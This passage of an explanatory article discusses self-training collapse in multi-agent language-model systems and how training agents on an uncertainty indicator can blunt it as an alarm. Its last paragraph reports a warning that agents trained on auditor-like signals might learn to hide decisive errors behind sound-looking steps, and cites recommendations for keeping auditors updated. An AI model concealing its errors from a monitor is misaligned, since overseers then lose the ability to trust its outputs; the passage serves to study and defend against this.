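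More varied sampling may not solve this. *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (2026) proves that exploration that treats all answers alike leaves their order of probability unchanged, so it can't correct a wrong majority. But collapse isn't inevitable. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) examines when majority votes can replace checked answers. Shafayat and colleagues suggest using a small set of problems with known answers to decide when to stop training.

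Tang and colleagues' agents did not collapse in this way, since their accuracy rose, but the training may still have made the indicator harder to interpret. When one of five agents was introducing errors, the untrained group answered 54.9% of GSM8K questions correctly, with a system-level uncertainty of 0.52. The trained group had similar accuracy, 56.2%, when three agents were introducing errors, but its uncertainty was only 0.29. An alarm that went off when the group's average uncertainty exceeded 0.4 would have flagged the untrained group but missed the trained one. This isn't a clean comparison, because the two groups had different numbers of faulty agents.

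An operator who trains agents on an indicator should recalibrate it afterwards on tasks with known answers and check whether it still separates right from wrong results. Keeping at least one indicator out of training would also be sensible. Zhang and colleagues warn that, with AgentForesight, agents trained on signals similar to the auditor's might learn to hide decisive errors behind steps that look sound. They recommend updating the auditor as the agents change and checking its verdicts against records of where each piece of information came from.
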